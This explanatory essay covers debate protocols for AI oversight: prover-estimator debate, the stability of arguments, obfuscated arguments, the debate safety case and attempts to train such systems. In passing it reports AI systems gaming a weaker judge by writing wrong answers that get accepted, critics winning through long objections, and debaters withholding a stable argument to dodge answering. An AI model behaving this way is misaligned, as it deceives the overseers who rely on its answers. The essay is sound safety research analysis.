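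The prover's strategy is simple. It always names the direction of the estimator's error correctly and then picks the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth. Number the rounds downwards from d to 1, and let e_k be the estimator's error about the claim in round k. Its largest error about the subclaims in that round is then e_(k−1). By stability, the error in the combined probability is at most ρ times that, so the prover earns at least

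(e_k − ρ e_(k−1)) / ρ^k

This may be negative, since the estimator can make its new probabilities worse than its old one. But the loss from e_(k−1) is at most e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1), and the prover earns exactly that amount back in the next round, where the weight is ρ times larger. At the end, the judge's verdict pays back e_0. Everything cancels except the first payment and a term for the estimator's original error:

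1/ρ^(d+1) + e_d (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1))

The second term is never negative, so the estimator can't gain by lying. Without stability, errors could grow by more than a factor of ρ between rounds, and the next reward would no longer offset the loss.

The table gives worked examples of debates with depth 1 and ρ = 4, which makes the weights 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The claim and all the subclaims in the second-to-last column are true unless stated otherwise in the argument. Whenever the estimator gives a true claim a probability below 1, the prover says that the probability is too low.

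| Argument | Estimator's probability for the claim | For each supporting subclaim | First payment | Consistency reward | Judge's verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 900 studies | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 600 of 900 studies | 0.20 | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 600 of 900 studies | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2125 |
| Ten necessary steps | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.025 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

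In the second row, the estimator gives a false answer about the drug and then true answers about the studies, so the prover is rewarded for the inconsistency. In the third row, the estimator keeps its false answer consistent by sometimes calling 150 of the favourable studies wrong, and the judge catches the error. The estimator's penalty is the same in both cases.

The ten-step argument has a ρ of 10, too high for these weights. The estimator says that exactly one step is false, so the combined probability is 0 and the prover loses a quarter of 0.40. The judge's verdict only makes up for that loss. If the prover had called 0.40 about right, the estimator could have told the truth about the steps, and the total would again have been 0.025. An honest prover with a true claim therefore earns less than half of the 0.0625 it would have earned against an honest estimator.

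Setting ρ to 10 would restore the guarantee but reduce the guaranteed reward to 0.01. The reduction is steeper in deeper debates. At depth 5, the guaranteed reward is 1/64 when ρ is 2, 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10.

### What a dishonest prover can gain

The other half of the theorem, soundness, does not require stability. For any strategy the prover chooses, some estimator of limited size can hold the prover's average reward to at most

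(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that more computing power makes smaller. With a depth of 5 and a ρ of 2, a prover that is right on 60 per cent of questions earns at most 0.0094 plus η, while one that is always right and has stable arguments can earn 0.0156. Training that rewards the prover for a higher score should therefore push it towards correct answers.

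The estimator achieves this by giving probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, as with the ten ranges of factors. The proof constructs the estimator in steps, each correcting a pattern in its errors that the prover could still gain from. A standard result on this kind of learning limits the number of corrections needed.

This construction proves that a suitable estimator exists and is not too large, but nobody could carry it out, because each correction requires the right answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving adds that the prover and estimator must have roughly the same knowledge. A much stronger prover might find arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

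The estimator's size also depends on ρ. Telling honest provers from dishonest ones requires η to be well below the guaranteed reward, and the limit on the estimator's size grows with 1/η². Raising ρ from 2 to 4 at a depth of 5 makes the reward 64 times smaller, so the limit becomes about 4,096 times larger.

The number of subclaims matters even more, because the estimator in the proof gives a probability to every possible combination of answers. Twelve studies have 4,096 combinations, while for 900 studies the number of combinations has 271 digits. The prover could not put all 900 studies into one step, but it could use twelve, eight of which favour the drug. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is still 4.

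Together, the two halves should limit how often the prover is wrong if training succeeds. Suppose the conditions for completeness each hold on 99 per cent of questions, η is 1 per cent of the guaranteed reward, and neither system can gain more than about another 1 per cent by changing its strategy after the prover has committed to one. The prover will then be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of questions. This is an average over the questions used in training, so it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

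### The 2026 correction

The June 2025 version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. An argument counted as stable if the conclusion changed little whenever all these probabilities were nearly right. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim averaged over the answers to the others.

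The majority of eleven shows why the difference matters. If all eleven subclaims are true and the estimator gives each a probability of at least 0.90, whatever the earlier answers were, then it gives the majority at most about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing. But an estimator might assign an 85 per cent chance to all eleven being true and a 15 per cent chance to a random six being false. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of about 0.92, so the estimator is off by only 0.08 on each subclaim but by 0.15 on the conclusion.

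Once the estimator has called a few subclaims false, it becomes likely to call more of them false, which makes its conditional probabilities badly wrong, so the old definition placed no limit on the damage. The prover can't rely on catching these large errors, because they appear only in the 15 per cent of cases where the estimator has begun to call subclaims false. On average, the prover can gain only the small marginal error.

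The old definition also required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink at every level. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that this excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all of its steps. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments. An argument could meet the old requirement by pooling many independent pieces of evidence for each elementary fact, as described earlier.

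With marginal probabilities, ρ is always at least 1, because an estimator can put all its doubt on a single block. The new theorem therefore lets errors grow in exchange for a smaller guaranteed reward for an honest prover. The change answers part of Barnes's objection, because a ten-step argument is now acceptable in principle. An argument with one necessary step followed by plenty of good evidence reduces the reward fairly little. But five levels of ten necessary steps would reduce it to one in a million, which is hardly a useful training signal.

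### Checking at random

Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The first debater divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can win at once by showing that the argument's ρ is above the agreed limit. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim the judge can settle.

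In the drug example, the first debater says that 600 of the 900 studies are sound and favour the drug. If the majority verdict is false, at least 150 of those 600 statements must be false, so a statement chosen at random is false with probability at least 1/4. The same reasoning applies to any argument if the second debater weights the random choice correctly, so that subclaims that matter more are chosen more often. When the conclusion is false, the chosen subclaim is then false with probability at least 1/ρ.

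After d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With d = 5 and ρ = 4, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would instead mean judging about 9.5 billion final claims.

This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate: its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The second debater also needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

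Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can question the human judge but knows nothing about how the judge reaches an answer. If even the best way of dividing a claim has a ρ of at least 4 at each of five levels, and every final question is different, a protocol needs to ask the judge at least 0.9 × 1,024, or about 920, questions to be right 95 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano suspected something like this in 2020, when they wrote that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

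## What fragile questions mean for AI oversight

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a true claim can count on a reward only if it has a stable argument, and a dishonest prover can never count on a reward. The protocol therefore errs only by rejecting some true claims, because nobody knows a stable argument for them.

A debate protocol can't easily make exceptions for fragile arguments. Suppose one prover offers ten true and necessary steps, and another offers nine true steps and a false one that neither debater can find. An estimator can respond to both arguments by claiming that exactly one step is false, without saying which. Neither prover can then point to a step whose probability is badly wrong, so any rule that rewarded the first prover would also reward the second.

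An honest prover can even lose more with a fragile argument than it would gain with a stable one. In the earlier examples with a depth of 1 and a ρ of 4, a stable argument guaranteed at least 0.0625. Now suppose the estimator gives a true ten-step claim a probability of 0.90 and then reports that exactly one step is false. A prover that called 0.90 too low receives 0.056 at the start, loses 0.225 for the apparent inconsistency and gets 0.10 back from the judge, for a total of about −0.07. Training should make provers avoid such arguments. Avoiding them does no harm if a stable argument is available, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one stable argument is enough, however many fragile ones there are.

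The guarantee weakens when some questions have no stable argument. In the earlier example, the prover would be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of questions. Suppose another 30 per cent have only fragile arguments, and an honest prover recognises these questions and declines to bet on them. The limit on wrong answers then rises to about 35 per cent. The prover may well be wrong less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

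In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say that the protocol returns no answer to fragile questions, while UK AISI warns that when a problem has no perfect answer, the current theorems would allow a debate to output anything. The warning is closer to the published rules, under which the prover always answers yes or no. To return no answer, the protocol would need an extra rule for withholding answers that score badly, and one debate's score is a noisy guide to whether its answer is right.

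### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, let the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken people a week or two. The company trains the agent through debate beforehand and keeps training it this way while it works. This training is supposed to keep the agent's bad actions rare, in a setting where a few of them can't do much damage.

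Stability matters for the claim that debate rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an infeasible procedure that would follow every line of argument to its end and ask a judge about every final claim. Training can only bring the debaters close to the results of that procedure, so the claim depends on the assumption that small errors along the way don't change the procedure's answers. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support this assumption and left the space for evidence blank.

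They don't think instability would make the agent dangerous, but they say the protocol is "not very useful" if stability fails for a large fraction of the relevant questions. The company wants the agent because people can't easily answer these questions themselves. If debate rejects most of the agent's answers, developers must either do without them or use them unchecked, and a deadline could tempt them to do the latter.

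The questions in the sketch may be especially prone to this. One such question is which rule a program should use to decide what context to store. Buhl and colleagues suspect that good answers often rest on research taste, which is learned from many past cases and is hard to lay out as a series of claims.

The company's precautions would reject more good work. In the sketch, the company uses a paper only if it survives all n debates. If each debate independently has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a sound paper, a sound paper will survive ten debates only 35 per cent of the time.

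### How common are fragile questions?

Beth Barnes, who worked on the debate experiments in which people encountered obfuscated arguments, discussed this with Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. One hope is that such arguments rarely matter in practice, because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know.

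Barnes thought counterexamples to this hope were easy to find and mentioned one from Paul Christiano, unsupervised translation. An AI might learn a language from a huge amount of text without seeing any translations. It could then translate a sentence correctly, but the basis for its translation would be spread over very many small patterns, and no short list of checkable claims would capture it.

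Barnes acknowledged that such cases may be relatively rare. The honest debaters in the experiments may also have argued badly by relying too little on independent lines of evidence. If so, the experiments overstate how many questions are fragile.

Irving agreed. He added that later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he wanted more experiments with people and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and wanted to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes's stricter test suits this problem better, because a protocol that fails on the fragile fifth of questions could still beat a baseline comfortably on average.

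Pfau, then at UK AISI, was more optimistic and expected language models to keep applying what they learn on checkable problems to looser ones, so the value of debate would depend on how much effort it takes to make this more reliable. To find out how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed "proof advice" problems. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can describe a different correct proof, so checking the mathematics won't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to argue about what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

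The test is attractive because the textbook supplies the right answer and the problems resemble the research advice that Buhl and colleagues have in mind. But a poor debater or an inattentive judge could also cause a wrong verdict. To isolate the effect of fragility, researchers would have to record the subclaims in each debate and see how many a judge could get wrong before the verdict changed.

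Since the July 2026 correction, there is less reason to worry about UK AISI's view, seemingly the most pessimistic of these, that most practical reasoning contains at least one unstable point. One such step now raises ρ only from 4 to 5 in the drug example. At a depth of 5, that lowers the guaranteed reward from 1/4,096 to 1/15,625, which is a large drop, but not enough to rule out the method. UK AISI's other objection still stands. The original theorems treated the unstable steps as known to everyone, including the estimator, but debaters arguing in ordinary language won't always notice which step everything else depends on.

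The serious cases are now questions with many necessary steps at several levels, and questions like the translation example, for which there may be no argument that people can check.

### Training a prover and an estimator

The first published attempt to train language models with this protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models acted as the judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

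Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator after every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and adjusted the prover after every fifth round to earn more reward. If the protocol had worked, the estimator would have become better calibrated and the prover would have become better at finding the estimator's mistakes.

Neither happened. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter prover drifted from the original claim to subclaims that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it had been given the passage.

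Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that a game can reward honesty in theory even if ordinary training can't find the honest strategy. That may be true, but their experiment is too small to establish it. They adjusted the 1-billion-parameter prover at most 20 times, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour, so it is not surprising that it didn't change. They acknowledge that small models and shallow debates probably contributed to the failure, and that they never tested obfuscated arguments.

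The experiment provides even less evidence about stability, which Guan and Hou assessed by whether the subclaims stayed relevant to the claim above them. Irrelevance is a more basic fault than fragility, since an error in an irrelevant subclaim's probability shouldn't affect the conclusion at all. A direct test would start with sensible decompositions whose answers are known, change a few of the answers and count how often the conclusion changes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the institute's research agenda, calls for experiments of roughly this kind with human participants, because researchers may never be able to prove that a protocol's arguments are stable.

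A later experiment with a simpler form of debate had better results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the solver's accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

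This is good evidence that debate can help in training, but the critic doesn't divide claims into subclaims or estimate probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test stability. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, presumably including those about correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also removed some useful detail. A judge that favors long objections can therefore reject true answers even when the argument for them is sound and robust.

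### Rescuing fragile questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend precisely on every step, while others, such as questions about noisy experimental data, do not. Debaters could then supply a machine-checked proof in Lean for every mathematical subclaim and debate the rest.

Proving a step removes the estimator's uncertainty about it, so if seven of ten necessary steps have proofs, only the other three count towards ρ. Proving steps has become much easier since AI agents began formalising very large proofs in weeks. It would solve the problem for most of mathematics and parts of software engineering. It does little for a claim that mixes exact and inexact parts in a single step. For example, a proof might establish that a program only contacts addresses on an approved list, but people would still have to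 decide whether the list is safe.

Under the new definition of stability, redundant evidence helps with empirical questions less than one might expect. The table shows how several changes affect an argument with ten necessary steps. The rewards are for a debate of depth 1, with ρ set to the value shown.

| Argument | ρ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three pieces of evidence for each step, any one of which is enough | 10 | 0.01 |
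| Three pieces of evidence for each step, at least two of which must hold | 15 | 0.004 |
| Three separate ten-step arguments, any one of which is enough | 10 | 0.01 |
| Seven of the ten steps proved by machine | 3 | 0.11 |
| No necessary steps, but two thirds of the studies agree | 4 | 0.06 |

Extra evidence doesn't lower ρ because the definition allows the estimator's doubts to be correlated in the worst possible way. Given three separate ten-step arguments, the estimator can use its usual tactic on all of them at once by claiming that each contains exactly one false step.

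If everyone had to treat the errors as independent, a step that needs any one of three pieces of evidence, each at 0.90, would fail only one time in a thousand. All ten steps would then hold with probability 0.99. The protocol can't assume this independence, for the same reasons that it is so hard to verify. Irving also warned that algebra can turn any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but only by introducing subclaims that the prover can't answer.

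Evidence is more useful when it replaces the necessary steps. To show that a drug works, a prover could trace ten steps of biochemistry or count the clinical trials, and the last row of the table shows why it should count the trials. This remedy suits medicine and much of social science, but it can't help with an untested drug or any other question where the chain of steps is the only argument available.

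Some fragile arguments are short enough to write out in full. Two levels of ten necessary steps produce only 100 final claims, and five levels produce 100,000, which an AI can still write down. In an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes the complete argument, the other looks for a faulty step, and the judge settles one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider having to write out the whole argument a significant sacrifice, because for a piece of software it would mean documenting how and why every part works. These short arguments are the clearest case of the tradeoff Barnes observed between stability and compactness. An argument can be fragile if it is small, but nobody could write out one with 99 subclaims at each of five levels.

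Debate protocols can also allow abstention on questions they can't handle, and the random-checking protocol of Li and colleagues makes this fairly easy. Users could record "no answer" when the second debater wins because the argument is too sensitive, and "false" when it wins because the judge finds a false claim. Abstaining doesn't resolve these questions, but it prevents people from mistaking an unproven claim for a refuted one. However, a system could avoid answering by offering a fragile argument and withholding a stable one. Penalising abstention would discourage this, but it would also penalise honest systems that have no better argument.

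The most ambitious proposal is to aim for honesty instead of correctness. As a first attempt at a definition, UK AISI suggests that an answer is honest if no small program built from the system's own abilities could do much better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. Such an answer would be the system's best guess, though it may be wrong. This could make oversight possible for forecasts and research advice, where a good guess is often all that anyone can offer. Nobody has yet proved that this weaker goal would reduce the need for stability.

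Better rules alone won't remove the difficulty that fragile arguments create, because Li and colleagues' lower bound applies to any protocol that uses no information about how the judge reaches a verdict. They suggest that researchers might get around the bound by using some structure in human judgement, though reading a person's judgement like a program seems implausible, or by using what the debaters know. Barnes had a similar hope for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw quickly. Mathematical insight often lets a mathematician tell at a glance which of ten lemmas looks wrong, but they can't use it to find which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

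### Other ways of combining uncertain steps

Safety cases, like debate, can build a verdict out of uncertain judgements. Engineers who write them sometimes assign a confidence to each piece of evidence and use these to calculate their confidence in the whole case. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that methods from this field might help with AI, including Bayesian networks that map how pieces of evidence relate.

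Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined such techniques in their 2017 paper, *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. They found that supporters had mostly relied on a worked example with a plausible result and had done little other testing. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results, and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before being used to approve a critical system.

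Suppose a system has ten hazards, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that they have controlled nine of them but only 10 per cent confident about the last. Averaging these figures gives a confidence of 90 per cent, but if the hazards are independent, the probability that all ten are under control is 9 per cent. The average does not measure that probability, even though it looks robust because changing any one figure by ten points moves it by only one. This weakness is more dangerous than debate's, because a mistake can just as easily lead to approving an unsafe system as to rejecting a safe one.

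Another approach is to grade an AI's reasoning one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each step of a mathematical solution is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts solved 78 per cent of the problems in a test set, compared with 72 per cent when the scores came from a grader trained only on final answers.

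Small errors in each step can greatly change the product of many step probabilities, but here the product only has to rank the attempts. If the grader is slightly too harsh on every step, solutions of equal length keep their order, but solutions of different lengths may switch places. For example, a solution with thirty steps at 0.99 scores 0.74, and one with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60. If the grader rates every step 0.02 lower, the scores become 0.40 and 0.48, and the shorter solution wins. Step-by-step grading also needs a grader that can recognise the faulty step, which an obfuscated argument makes difficult.

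In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain its observations, weigh them by the evidence and answer questions by averaging over them. It could also block another AI's action if the probability of harm exceeded a threshold. Its main advantage is that a theory can include a shared assumption. If ten studies depend on one assumption, a theory in which it is false can account for all ten at once.

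The average across theories can still be very sensitive to the weight given to an unlikely one. Suppose a system may act only if the risk of harm is below 1 in 10,000. The risk of a particular action is one in a million under the leading theory and 10 per cent under a rival. If the system gives the rival a weight of 0.0005, the total risk is about 1 in 20,000 and the action goes ahead. If the weight should have been 0.01, the true risk was about 1 in 1,000. An error of less than one percentage point has then led the system to take an action with ten times the acceptable risk.

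A real system would have to approximate these weights. UK AISI notes that even basic Bayesian inference takes exponential time in general, and suggests settling for answers that a limited observer can't tell apart from the exact ones. Such a standard needs a margin of error, and a margin of one percentage point would allow the mistake in the example.
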